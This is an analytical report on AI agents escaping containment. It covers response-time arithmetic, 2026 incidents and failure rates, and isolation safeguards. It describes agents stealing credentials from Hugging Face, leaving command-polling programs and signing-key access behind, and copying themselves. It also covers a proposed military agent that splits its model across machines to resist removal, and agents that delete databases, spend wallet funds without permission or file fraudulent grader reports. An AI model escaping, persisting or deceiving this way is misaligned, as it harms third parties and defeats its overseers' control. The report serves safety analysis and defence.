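An outcome is irreversible if no available action can restore what people lost in time to help. Operators can restart a grid, but that does not undo the harm to a patient whose ventilator stopped during the blackout. Whether a containment failure is irreversible depends on what the agent did and how soon people stopped it.

### Five kinds of lasting harm

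Destroyed data is permanently lost only if no copy exists, and the owner may not know at first whether one does. After a coding agent deleted the PocketOS database, the founder began rebuilding what he could from payment records, calendars and emails, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The host, which keeps disaster backups in addition to its customers' own, later restored the data, but Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

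Nobody can take back a disclosed secret, but the owner can make some secrets useless by replacing them. OpenAI says that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials by the time OpenAI contacted it about them, so the stolen copies of those two no longer worked. People can't replace their personal information this way, so when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read one person's private details on a stranger's machine, that person had no equivalent remedy.

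Physical damage also varies in whether it can be undone. A company could replace the generator in the Aurora test, but a technician standing next to it could have been killed.

Harm can also continue after a recall if other people have already installed or copied what was recalled. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package was public for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it automatically, as Anthropic reported in July. The removal changed nothing on the 15 outside systems that had already run it. Those systems happened to belong to security firms of a kind that installs new packages in isolation to check them, as Anthropic points out. Ordinary companies would have had less protection, and the registry could not have deleted the package from their computers.

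Finally, an agent or the access it obtained may persist where nobody can remove it. This did not happen in any public case from 2026. OpenAI came close when agents regained control of its package service, but it ran that service and could take it offline. It could not have shut down a copy of an agent on a stranger's computer abroad.

### The response-time condition

Response time runs from an agent's first out-of-bounds act until people have detected it, decided what to do and stopped the agent. Let *T* be the time from that same first act to the first irreversible one. People can prevent irreversible harm only if:

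*detection + decision + stopping < T*

The table applies this to three failures. Its numbers are invented, except for the nine seconds that the PocketOS deletion took.

| | *T* | Detection | Decision | Stopping | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File deletion | 9 seconds | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 7 minutes |
| Data leak | 30 minutes | 35 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 55 minutes |
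| Power plant fault | 40 seconds | 10 seconds | 60 seconds | 5 seconds | 75 seconds |

The response comes too late in every row, but the remedies differ. Staff could not respond to the file deletion within nine seconds, however much they practiced. But if the host keeps deleted files for 48 hours before erasing them, *T* becomes 48 hours and a seven-minute response is fast enough.

In the data leak, the agent opens a connection to an unapproved address after five minutes, but the alarm reacts only to the volume of outgoing data. An alarm on the connection itself would cut the response time to 25 minutes (5 + 15 + 5), which is just soon enough. In the power plant, the agent closes a cooling valve and the machine overheats within 40 seconds. The operator can hardly decide any faster, so the plant needs an automatic cut-out.

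Responding quickly still matters after the deadline. If the deadline is 30 minutes and the leak then releases 1,000 records a minute, 25,000 records are lost when the response takes 55 minutes and 80,000 when it takes 110. But if the agent leaks a single password, the whole loss happens at once.

Sometimes *T* is zero because the first wrong act is also the irreversible one. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a failure identified by Microsoft's AI red team, in which an agent asked to "get rid of" one record deletes an entire database table. The paper points out that an agent usually fills gaps in its instructions without telling anyone or recording what it assumed, so no one has a chance to object. An early irreversible step also limits later corrections. For instance, an agent that has submitted a wrong regulatory form can only send an amendment.

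### How long people took in 2026

Real responses took much longer than minutes, as the dates in the next table show. For OpenAI, the count starts when the agents got back on the internet after staff had rebuilt the package service.

| Incident | First out-of-bounds act | Detection | How the runs ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 July, 00:06 UTC | 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Staff began stopping them at 17:37 UTC on 19 July |
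| AISI | 25 July | 28 July, in the morning | Staff ended all of them within an hour of the alert |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April at the earliest | 24 July | They were already over |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | It was already over |

OpenAI's agents obtained their first secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, about 76 hours after they reached the internet. OpenAI staff had more than three days to prevent that loss, but they took about 281 hours from the same point to begin stopping the runs. Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access six days before that, without knowing whose they were.

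The delay occurred despite warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something inside the research network was scanning other machines. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way further into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

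It could have been stopped on 27 June, two weeks before the agents took Hugging Face's secrets. Stopping it might not have been enough, because agents in later runs found another way out after the service had been rebuilt. But detection and diagnosis had both worked by that date, and the failure was the decision not to stop it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

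Even after the decisive alert on 19 July, the agents kept operating for five and a half hours. In that time they read 956 secrets from a credential storage service, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took control of a host machine and created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later. One agent solved its assigned task at 17:34, three minutes before staff began stopping the runs.

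AISI acted much faster once it knew of the failure. Almost all of its three-day delay came before detection, which depended partly on luck. AISI says its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself, so an agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

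Nobody at Anthropic intervened in the runs. Mythos 5's session timed out while it was preparing another malicious package, and the early Opus 4.6 used up its budget. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the target stopped responding. The internal research model ended its own attack. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began, but this could only prevent new incidents. The two victims it initially reached had not noticed anything either.

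OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. The agents needed 76 hours in all, but their last step took about three minutes. An agent uploaded a specially made dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35 on 11 July, and Hugging Face's system disclosed the secrets at 04:38. An alarm at the upload would have come too late, so the one-hour target helps only if monitors catch something earlier. OpenAI believes its present monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it expanded them after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

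### Why stopping an agent does not undo its effects

Ending a run prevents the model from choosing further actions but does not undo what it has already sent or changed. OpenAI's agents regained administrator access on 19 July using leftover material that included the package service's signing key, which the service uses to verify administrators. The key was in storage that the new agents could read without logging in, and they could use it to issue themselves new administrator credentials at any time. Neither deleting an account nor ending the runs that had stolen the key would have locked them out.

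Software that an agent leaves behind can run after the agent has stopped. On Hugging Face's workers, OpenAI's agents installed a small program that checked for new commands every five seconds. Such a program will carry out commands from anyone able to post them. In OpenAI's own package service, an agent replaced a trusted package with its own software. OpenAI found no sign that another system had run the replacement, but a test machine could have loaded it at its next restart.

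Training can also preserve the effects of a containment failure. OpenAI had trained the model behind the July message board while an earlier board and an unintended route to the internet existed. Rebuilding the service removed the earlier board but could not remove what the model had learned from using it. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model and others derived from it.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of models by 23 July, but then found one more version in light use and shut it down on 29 July. Copies on other people's machines would be considerably harder to find than this version, which OpenAI had overlooked on its own. AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what its agents had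 left there, including accounts that later agents had already picked up.

### What an agent needs to survive outside

Stopping one run of an agent would be almost pointless if the agent could copy itself. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that agents built on two openly available models copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The task was easier than the title suggests, because each agent was told to replicate, ran on a machine that held its own model files, and faced no security team trying to stop it. It had to copy those files and start a second program.

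*RepliBench* (AISI, 2025) later tested the parts of the problem separately: obtaining computers and money, copying a model out of its developer's systems, installing it elsewhere and keeping it running. The best of five models had better than even odds of success within ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but on only nine when AISI used the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up an agent that would last. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported that two leading models scored above 60% on its replication tests, but judged that an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Models have improved so much since then that failures in these tests are poor evidence of what current models cannot do.

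The 2026 incidents offer indirect evidence about the same parts. OpenAI's agents acquired an outside machine, storage and working credentials, all of which an escaped agent would need. Mythos 5 got an email address but failed to get money, even for a phone number. None of this was an escape, because the models were still running on their testers' systems or on systems the testers paid for, and the outside machines only carried out commands. Anthropic says Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three incidents the company disclosed in July.

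An agent's own model is probably the hardest part to obtain. The files of a leading commercial model are very large, and the developer guards them. An agent could instead run a small program elsewhere that calls the developer's model with a stolen key, but the developer can cut it off by cancelling the key. An agent built on an openly downloadable model doesn't face this obstacle, because anyone can copy the model. It would still need suitable chips, electricity that somebody pays for or doesn't notice being used, and a way to restart after a crash.

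### Would a military cyber agent be harder to remove?

A government might supply all of this deliberately. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that fully autonomous cyber weapons could escape their makers and then resist removal. They use a standard seven-stage description of a cyberattack, from researching the target to carrying out the mission. In 2025 they found AI tools that could handle every stage except the last, where an agent has to pursue its final objective unaided, and they thought the remaining work was mostly integration. The attack on Hugging Face has since strengthened this part of their case, because agents linked many of those stages without human direction.

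They then argue that states have motives to deploy such agents. Threatening another country's electricity, fuel or water is a powerful form of coercion. A small state might also want a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if the government is destroyed or cut off. Competition would then push states to deploy the agents before testing them properly.

Dubber and Lazar argue that an agent could make itself hard to remove by copying its model. It could divide the model among machines in many countries and store each part several times, so that the network repairs itself when defenders remove some machines. They accept that a single copy in one data centre is fragile.

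An agent that runs its model across several machines could make it more reliable by storing each part on more than one. Suppose the model needs ten machines, each holding a different part, and each has a 5% chance of going offline on a given day. The chance that all ten keep working that day is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If three machines hold each part, the chance that at least one copy of every part stays online is (1 − 0.05^3)^10, or about 99.9%. But the agent then has to hide 30 machines instead of ten. If each owner has a 1% chance per day of noticing the intruder, the chance that at least one does rises from about 10% to 26%. The 5% and 1% rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that machines fail independently and owners notice independently.

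Defenders could disable the agent without finding every fragment, although Dubber and Lazar may be right that they would have to find them all to be certain of success. In the example, removing all three copies of any one part would leave the other 27 machines with a model that cannot run. Defenders would have to do this before the network made new copies, so the outcome again depends on whether they can work faster than the network.

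Autonomous systems may be too brittle to operate without supervision, but this may be less of a problem on a network than on a battlefield, because network traffic follows precise rules and is easier for software to interpret. Even without being able to adapt, WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms of a few hundred kilobytes each, together caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017. They are good evidence that crude software can do enormous harm, but weaker evidence that it can resist removal. WannaCry's first wave largely stopped after a researcher registered a web address that the worm checked before spreading.

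Another objection is that a large model's network traffic would reveal it. Dubber and Lazar answer that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large companies without being detected quickly. But a thief needs to move the data only once, whereas a divided model has to pass data between its parts every time it produces text, and it occupies expensive chips that somebody is paying for. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that delays and limited bandwidth would make the model slower and easier to detect, but they expect engineers to overcome these problems within a few years.

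They also doubt that a ban would work, because cyber weapons are cheap, easy to deny and hard to inspect. When they wrote, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. They argue plausibly that one would be difficult to eradicate, but a model scattered widely enough to survive may be too slow to mount a serious attack.

### Permanent loss and loss of control

The size of a failure does not determine whether it is permanent. The vet's practice that loses ten animals' histories never gets them back, though it can switch off its agent and carry on. The Iberian blackout affected two countries, but operators had restored both transmission grids within a day.

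Loss of control at the scale of a society would mean that people could no longer stop or correct the systems that essential services depend on, so the response time would have no end. To cause this, an escaped agent would have to survive attempts to shut it down, reach many services and damage them faster than people could repair them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked across several companies' systems for days, but two companies ended the attack with ordinary measures, by cutting off access and stopping runs.

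Dubber and Lazar make a similar distinction. They compare a single runaway weapon to an industrial accident, since it eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, and reserve the word "catastrophe" for losses on the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami or worse. They criticise other writers for showing that such a disaster is conceivable without explaining how it would happen. They explain persistence in detail themselves, but say much less about how a hidden agent would keep power or water off long enough to cause losses of that size.

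"Gradual Disempowerment", a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower route to irreversible damage, in which AI takes over more of the work of the economy and government until institutions rely less on people and respond less to their interests. This can happen without a containment failure. A waterworks could have a working off switch for its agent but be unable to use it because nobody left on the staff knows how to run the pumps.

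## How likely containment failure is

AI agents repeatedly exceeded their limits in 2026, but no public case ended in a catastrophe, meaning harm that is both very large and irreversible. That record can look alarming or reassuring, depending on whether one is estimating the chance that an agent exceeds its limits or the chance that it causes a catastrophe. Agents may often exceed their limits but rarely do serious harm, and people can repair much of that harm.

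### From a failure to a catastrophe

The chance that a run ends in catastrophe is a product of three probabilities:

*P(catastrophe) = P(containment fails) × P(serious harm, if containment fails) × P(catastrophe, if there is serious harm)*

Most of the 2026 evidence concerns only the chance that containment fails. The test incidents described so far number about ten: four at Anthropic, three at Google, and one each at OpenAI, Meta and AISI. If one failure in ten did serious harm, and one serious harm in ten was a catastrophe, one failure in 100 would be catastrophic. The chance of ten failures without a catastrophe would then be 0.99^10, or about 90%. If both shares were one in 1,000 instead, one failure in a million would be catastrophic, and ten failures would almost certainly pass without a catastrophe. The record fits both assumptions about equally well, although the first makes a catastrophic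 failure 10,000 times more likely.

The immediate consequences at Hugging Face were limited, but Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. A figure for harm per failure at a software company therefore can't be used for a utility.

### Counting failures in tests

In AISI's test, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. The runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Treating the runs as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14.4% for the underlying rate. If each run provided only half as much information as an independent one, the interval would widen to about 3.6% to 17.8%.

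The rate also varied widely between models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. The 8.2% average therefore depends partly on how many runs AISI gave each model.

Anthropic's first review found 6 runs out of 141,006, which is about 4 in 100,000, or one run in 23,500. If *p* is the chance of failure in one run, the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent runs is:

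*1 − (1 − p)^n*

At Anthropic's rate, the chance of at least one failure passes one half at about 16,300 runs. A company that made 1,000 comparable runs a day would more likely than not see a failure within 17 days. However, four of the six failures were attacks on the same organisation, caused by the same coincidence of names. Counting those four as one leaves three failures and doubles the number of runs to about 32,600.

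The estimate depends even more on the choice of denominator. Anthropic's wider search found seven runs in about 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million, about 2,900 times lower than one in 23,500. Both calculations are correct, but the larger collection included many evaluations unrelated to hacking, as well as training runs and the logs of subordinate agents. Even the smaller collection counts runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it did. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which an agent had an open connection, a reason to use it and no obvious permitted way to finish its task.

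### Why the rates do not transfer to ordinary use

These rates overstate the risk in ordinary use for several reasons. The developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. When Anthropic tested its safeguards on the transcripts, it found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. The agents were also told to break into something, and some had tasks they could not complete as intended. Each of Anthropic's runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which gave the model far more opportunities to go wrong than a short office task would.

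Other features make the rates too low. Investigators can count only what they detect, and Anthropic's first review missed one of the seven runs. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that nothing around it was real. Detection may therefore be worst when a model's reasoning justifies an attack, so the missing cases may differ from the known ones.

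More capable models can find more ways past a barrier, which should raise the rate of containment failure per run over time. But models' inclinations can also change, and the newer Claude models overreached less often in simulation than Mythos 5 did. More deployments raise the number of failures without changing the rate per run. If containment failed once in every 10 million runs and there were 100 million runs a day worldwide, it would fail ten times a day.

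Damage also happens outside tests. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records reports that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire business databases without their consent. The entry's explanation is machine-written and therefore unreliable on details, but it is consistent with the database deletions that companies had already described.

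### Nineteen cases at OpenAI

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. (The match with AISI's count of 19 actions is a coincidence.) All 19 cases are examples of misalignment, and some were clearly containment failures. One agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". The wallet appears to have been for testing, so the loss was probably small. In the latest case, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses as an automatic grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. That is misconduct, but not obviously a containment failure.

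Nineteen cases can't give a failure rate without a total number of runs. They don't reliably show a trend either, because OpenAI typically found or disclosed cases months after they happened. It added four in October, all from June, and had not known about three of them until August or September. Most of the nineteen date from May or June. The problem may have faded since then, as OpenAI has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, but some cases from the autumn may not have been found or disclosed yet.

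OpenAI also decides what to publish, under a voluntary framework set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a German-language coding wiki, where they reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the incident because it was similar to cases it had already shared. A list that leaves out similar cases can't measure how often they happen, though it may be a sensible way to inform readers about kinds of misbehaviour.

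Outsiders have searched for and found further activity, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. A public database, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, relies mostly on what companies choose to reveal, and its compilers say they cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. The number of known failures is therefore a minimum. A large disaster at a power or water company would be hard to conceal, even if its cause were easy to hide, so the hidden failures are not necessarily catastrophic.

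### What a clean record proves

If the chance of a catastrophe in each trial is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a simple approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three:

*with no catastrophe in n trials, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3 ÷ n*

The five models that behaved well in AISI's test had 44 clean runs between them. That puts the 95% upper bound on their failure rate at about 3 ÷ 44, or 6.8%, so they could still fail about once in every 15 runs. Showing with the same confidence that failures happen less than once in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 clean runs.

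None of the roughly ten test incidents was catastrophic. The approximation is a little loose for a sample this small, and the exact upper bound on the share of such failures that would be catastrophic is 26%. The record is therefore consistent with one in four being a catastrophe. Hardly anyone thinks the true share is that high, but that judgment is based on what the agents could reach, not on the number of incidents.

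Anthropic's wider search would give a far tighter bound, about one in 160 million (3 ÷ 481 million), if it would have caught every serious case and the transcripts were independent. If it caught only half of the serious cases, the bound would double. Many of the transcripts also come from the same models doing similar exercises, so they may not be independent. Raftari considers a clean review weak evidence unless the organisation can show that it had all the transcripts, the logs were intact, the search was sensitive enough and someone independent checked it. Even a large review of coding and hacking exercises reveals little about agents that run a power grid.

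Clean records at utilities would be more relevant but would accumulate slowly. If 50 utilities each ran an agent for a year without a disaster, the upper bound on the disaster rate would be 6% per utility per year. If 1,000 utilities then adopted the agent because of that record, the record would still be consistent with up to 60 disasters a year among them.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

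Because the counts are inconclusive, people also argue from general theories of how complex systems fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed one after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity, where small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling, where one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. By "normal" he meant that accidents are inherent in such systems, not that they are frequent.

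According to Perrow's theory, adding a safeguard can create new ways for a system to fail, because the safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966 a metal plate added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure broke loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Even safeguards that do no damage can fail together. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 times and are independent, both fail once in 10,000. But if one time in ten the cause of the first failure also disables the second safeguard, both fail about once in 900.

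High-reliability theory is the opposing view. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few serious accidents, including air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. They attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks, a habit of reporting mistakes and a willingness to let junior staff halt an operation. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of near misses and concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow's theory.

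OpenAI's package service shows the kind of complexity Perrow had in mind. It was meant only to supply packages, but Raftari points out that it also acted as a target for agents seeking more privileges and a memory shared between runs. But the system was not tightly coupled, since staff had days to act and had already received warnings. A carrier crew that behaved as the Berkeley group described would have stopped the tests in June. The incident is therefore better evidence of poor practice than of an unavoidable accident.

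AI developers may still find it hard to become as reliable as a carrier crew. Carrier crews and air traffic controllers had decades to learn how fairly stable equipment behaves, whereas developers replace their models every few months. The Berkeley group also chose its organisations because they had done well, so its work can't show how many others adopted the same habits and failed anyway. A weakness of Perrow's theory is that a supporter can find some complexity to blame after almost any accident. The theory fits a power grid better than a software test, since good practice could not have given the Iberian grid operators time to think.

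### The computability argument

Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) offered a different reason to expect failure, based on the limits of what computers can decide. Their proof works by contradiction:

1. Assume that someone has a perfect checker. It takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running the program will harm people.
2. Write a new program that first simulates some other program, chosen freely, and does something harmful only if the simulated program finishes.
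3. The new program is harmful exactly when the simulated one finishes, so the checker could determine whether any program ever finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) adds that watching a harmful program run for long enough will eventually reveal the harmful act, but no general procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program. An observer who has seen no harm can't know whether it is still to come. This is a problem for a water company that wants assurance that the agent is safe before connecting it.

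The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) collects many similar theorems. Several of them follow from Rice's theorem of 1953, which covers nearly every question about what a program will do, so the number of theorems is not a measure of how hard the problem is.

The usual reply is that engineers can block an action without predicting whether the agent will attempt it. According to work by Ray, summarised in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), a gate in front of an agent's tools can enforce a rule, roughly, if the agent's actions so far are enough to determine whether it has broken that rule.

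Limiting the programs an agent can run can also make it possible to predict what they will do. Running a program in isolation for a fixed number of steps shows whether it performs a forbidden act within those steps. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) therefore proposes AI systems that are guaranteed to halt. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) describes a drawback: a restricted system can express less and so do less. An agent with an unrestricted shell has none of the protection these limits provide.

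*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) objects that a guarantee may not last, and proves that no general procedure can decide whether confinement survives a change to the system. This objection matters for agents that rewrite their own instructions or install new software. But the theorem again covers all possible systems at once. An operator can refuse unchecked changes and keep the gate where the agent cannot alter it.

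The reply has a more practical weakness, which doesn't depend on any theorem about halting. A gate can enforce only the rules someone gave it. In the earlier water company example, a gate would have let through the command to turn the pumps off, because that command was permitted and only the faulty level sensor made it dangerous.

None of this gives a probability of containment failure. A problem can be undecidable in general but easy in nearly every case that comes up. For example, programmers can usually check that ordinary code will finish running. Alfonseca and colleagues ruled out one way of reducing the chance of failure to zero, but their proof holds whether containment fails every day or once in a million years.

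### Ordinary errors and planning for failure

Some security professionals think the 2026 incidents were less remarkable than news coverage made them seem. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, describes them as containment failures. He points out that the Anthropic models got in through weak passwords, services without a login and an exposed debugging page, and argues that controls that stop a human intruder also stop an agent. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues similarly about OpenAI and regards its shared package service as a classic isolation failure.

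They are largely right about the causes, since most of the boundaries that failed in these incidents had weaknesses with known fixes. The argument is less convincing as a forecast. McKerchar writes that the same security fundamentals have decided outcomes for three decades, yet weak passwords are still common. If organisations haven't fixed such errors by now, agents will probably keep finding them. OpenAI's agents also used previously unknown software flaws, which no checklist of known weaknesses would have covered.

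In any case, both writers recommend planning for containment to fail. Horatau notes that the makers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that an attacker will eventually break the sandbox, so they add layers to limit the damage. McKerchar advises assuming that an agent can reach the whole internet until the containment is shown to prevent this. AISI drew the same conclusion from its own incident and now says evaluations should assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit.

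It makes sense to plan as if containment will fail, even if failure is unlikely, when the harm could be large and the precaution is affordable. Architects put fire doors in buildings that will probably never burn because the doors cost little compared with a fire that spreads. This assumption makes less sense for an agent that sorts backed-up holiday photographs, since elaborate precautions could cost more than occasionally losing an album.

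Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, shift the emphasis from preventing failures to withstanding them. They regard AI as a transformative technology but expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They favour a range of defences, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected. They emphasise resilience partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case a careful developer can't protect a hospital from an agent that someone else built.

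In the formula, resilience lowers the chance that a failure becomes serious harm or a catastrophe. It is valuable because it helps even if estimates of the failure rate are badly wrong, as they may well be. It helps less where the harm is irreversible from the start.

In an earlier essay along the same lines, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expected safety concerns to slow the adoption of AI in high-stakes settings. If they are right, few agents will control dangerous equipment before people understand them better. But the Australian guidance describes agents as increasingly present in critical infrastructure, which suggests that these concerns are not delaying adoption everywhere. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and people who expect much more dramatic effects from AI jointly recommended keeping it from autonomously controlling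 critical systems, though they disagree about how likely failure is.

### A small chance of a very large loss

Suppose a water company can save $2 million a year by letting an agent control its treatment plant. Each year the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a mass poisoning, a loss valued at $5 billion. These numbers are invented. The expected loss is $5 million a year, so on average the agent costs $3 million a year more than it saves. But there is a 99% chance that ten years pass without a poisoning, and a manager who looked only at those ten years would see $20 million in savings and no harm.

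The agent breaks even when the annual chance of a poisoning is 1 in 2,500 ($2 million ÷ $5 billion). By the rule of three, it would take about 7,500 plant-years without a poisoning to show from experience alone that the chance is lower than this.

The company might still want the agent, which saves it $2 million a year. If the company is worth only $500 million, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $0.5 million a year, and the town bears the rest.

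Waiting can be worth more than accepting or rejecting the agent now if people will learn something in the meantime. Suppose the 1 in 1,000 figure averages two equally likely possibilities: the agent is unsafe and has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a poisoning each year, or it is safe and the chance is negligible. Suppose also that tests will show which is true after one year. The table gives the expected net benefit over ten years for two sizes of loss.

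| Choice | Loss of $5 billion | Loss of $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Connect now, with no way back | −$30 million | +$5 million |
| Connect now, disconnect after a year if unsafe | +$6 million | +$9.5 million |
| Wait a year, connect only if safe | +$9 million | +$9 million |

Waiting gives up the first year's savings but leaves nine years of savings if the agent turns out to be safe, so its expected value is 0.5 × 9 × $2 million, or $9 million. With the larger loss, waiting is the best choice even for a company that could disconnect the agent later. With the smaller loss, connecting now is slightly better if the company can disconnect the agent, and clearly worse if it can't, for example because nobody remembers how to run the plant by hand. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974, in the context of environmental damage, that keeping a choice open has value of its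 own when the decision can't be reversed and better information is coming.

The case for waiting is weaker if the agent would prevent harm, say by detecting contamination that staff miss, because delay then leads to deaths as well as financial losses. The case also depends on the tests being informative. Ruling out a 1 in 500 annual chance from experience alone would take about 1,500 plant-years, so a company that waits a year and watches only its own plant would learn almost nothing. If every company waited for the others, there would be no experience to learn from. Most of the information would have to come from simulations, near misses at other plants, and agents that advise the operators without controlling anything.

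## Limiting what a connected agent can reach and do

Even an agent that only advises operators needs data, and usually a network connection to get it. An organisation can limit what an agent reaches and does at several points, from the network cable to the person who approves a deletion. Each safeguard blocks something different, makes the agent less useful in some way, and can fail in at least one known way.

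### Leaving the agent disconnected

An agent with no network connection can't enter someone else's server, however capable it is. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that security experts think tests of the most capable models may now need a fully isolated environment, because OpenAI's agents got past ordinary network restrictions.

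Disconnecting an agent removes most of what people want it for, since a procurement agent can't send an order without a connection. Disconnection is less of a problem in tests, but it makes them less realistic, which is why AISI gave its agents internet access.

Attempts to disconnect an agent tend to fail because of a link nobody knows about. All four Anthropic incidents happened in tests that should have been offline. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape beforehand, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Even then, the sandbox stays connected to the servers that run the model, because it has to exchange text with them.

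### Separate machines and networks

An organisation whose agent must run code can choose where that code runs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three arrangements. Its chat service runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's own servers. Claude Code, its coding agent, works on the user's computer in a sandbox that has no network access by default. Cowork, a product for office workers, runs code in a virtual machine that sees only the folders the user selects. The agent can still ruin the files in those folders, but it cannot reach others on the computer.

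Restricting an agent's file access works only if its network access is also restricted, and vice versa. Anthropic points out that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it can read, and that one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and then get onto the network.

Isolation also causes practical problems. In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any start-up failure made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and left only code execution inside. The virtual machine also prevented customers' security software from detecting what the agent was doing. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not live monitoring.

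The widely used isolation software in these products held up well, but a filter Anthropic had written itself failed. Standard software can still fail against agents trained to find flaws. OpenAI reports that on 19 July its agents escaped a container through a publicly known Linux vulnerability because the host machine was still running the vulnerable version.

### Approved destinations only

A firewall can block every address except those on an approved list. Such a list would have kept the Anthropic and Google agents away from the companies they entered. Somebody has to maintain the list, though, and legitimate work stops whenever an address it needs is missing.

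The main weakness of a list of approved addresses is that an address may offer functions the owner didn't mean to allow. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service to function, so that address was on its list. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could lead the agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants the agent every function available there. It now also checks that each request carries the token issued for that session. AISI's agents would have posed a similar problem, because their list would probably have included GitHub, which hosts many security tools and is where Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code.

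A list of approved addresses can still block a harmful transfer when the model fails to refuse it. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a routine-looking prompt into Claude Code that told it to send login details to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the request came from the user, a filter for suspicious instructions had nothing to detect, but a block on unapproved addresses would have stopped the transfer.

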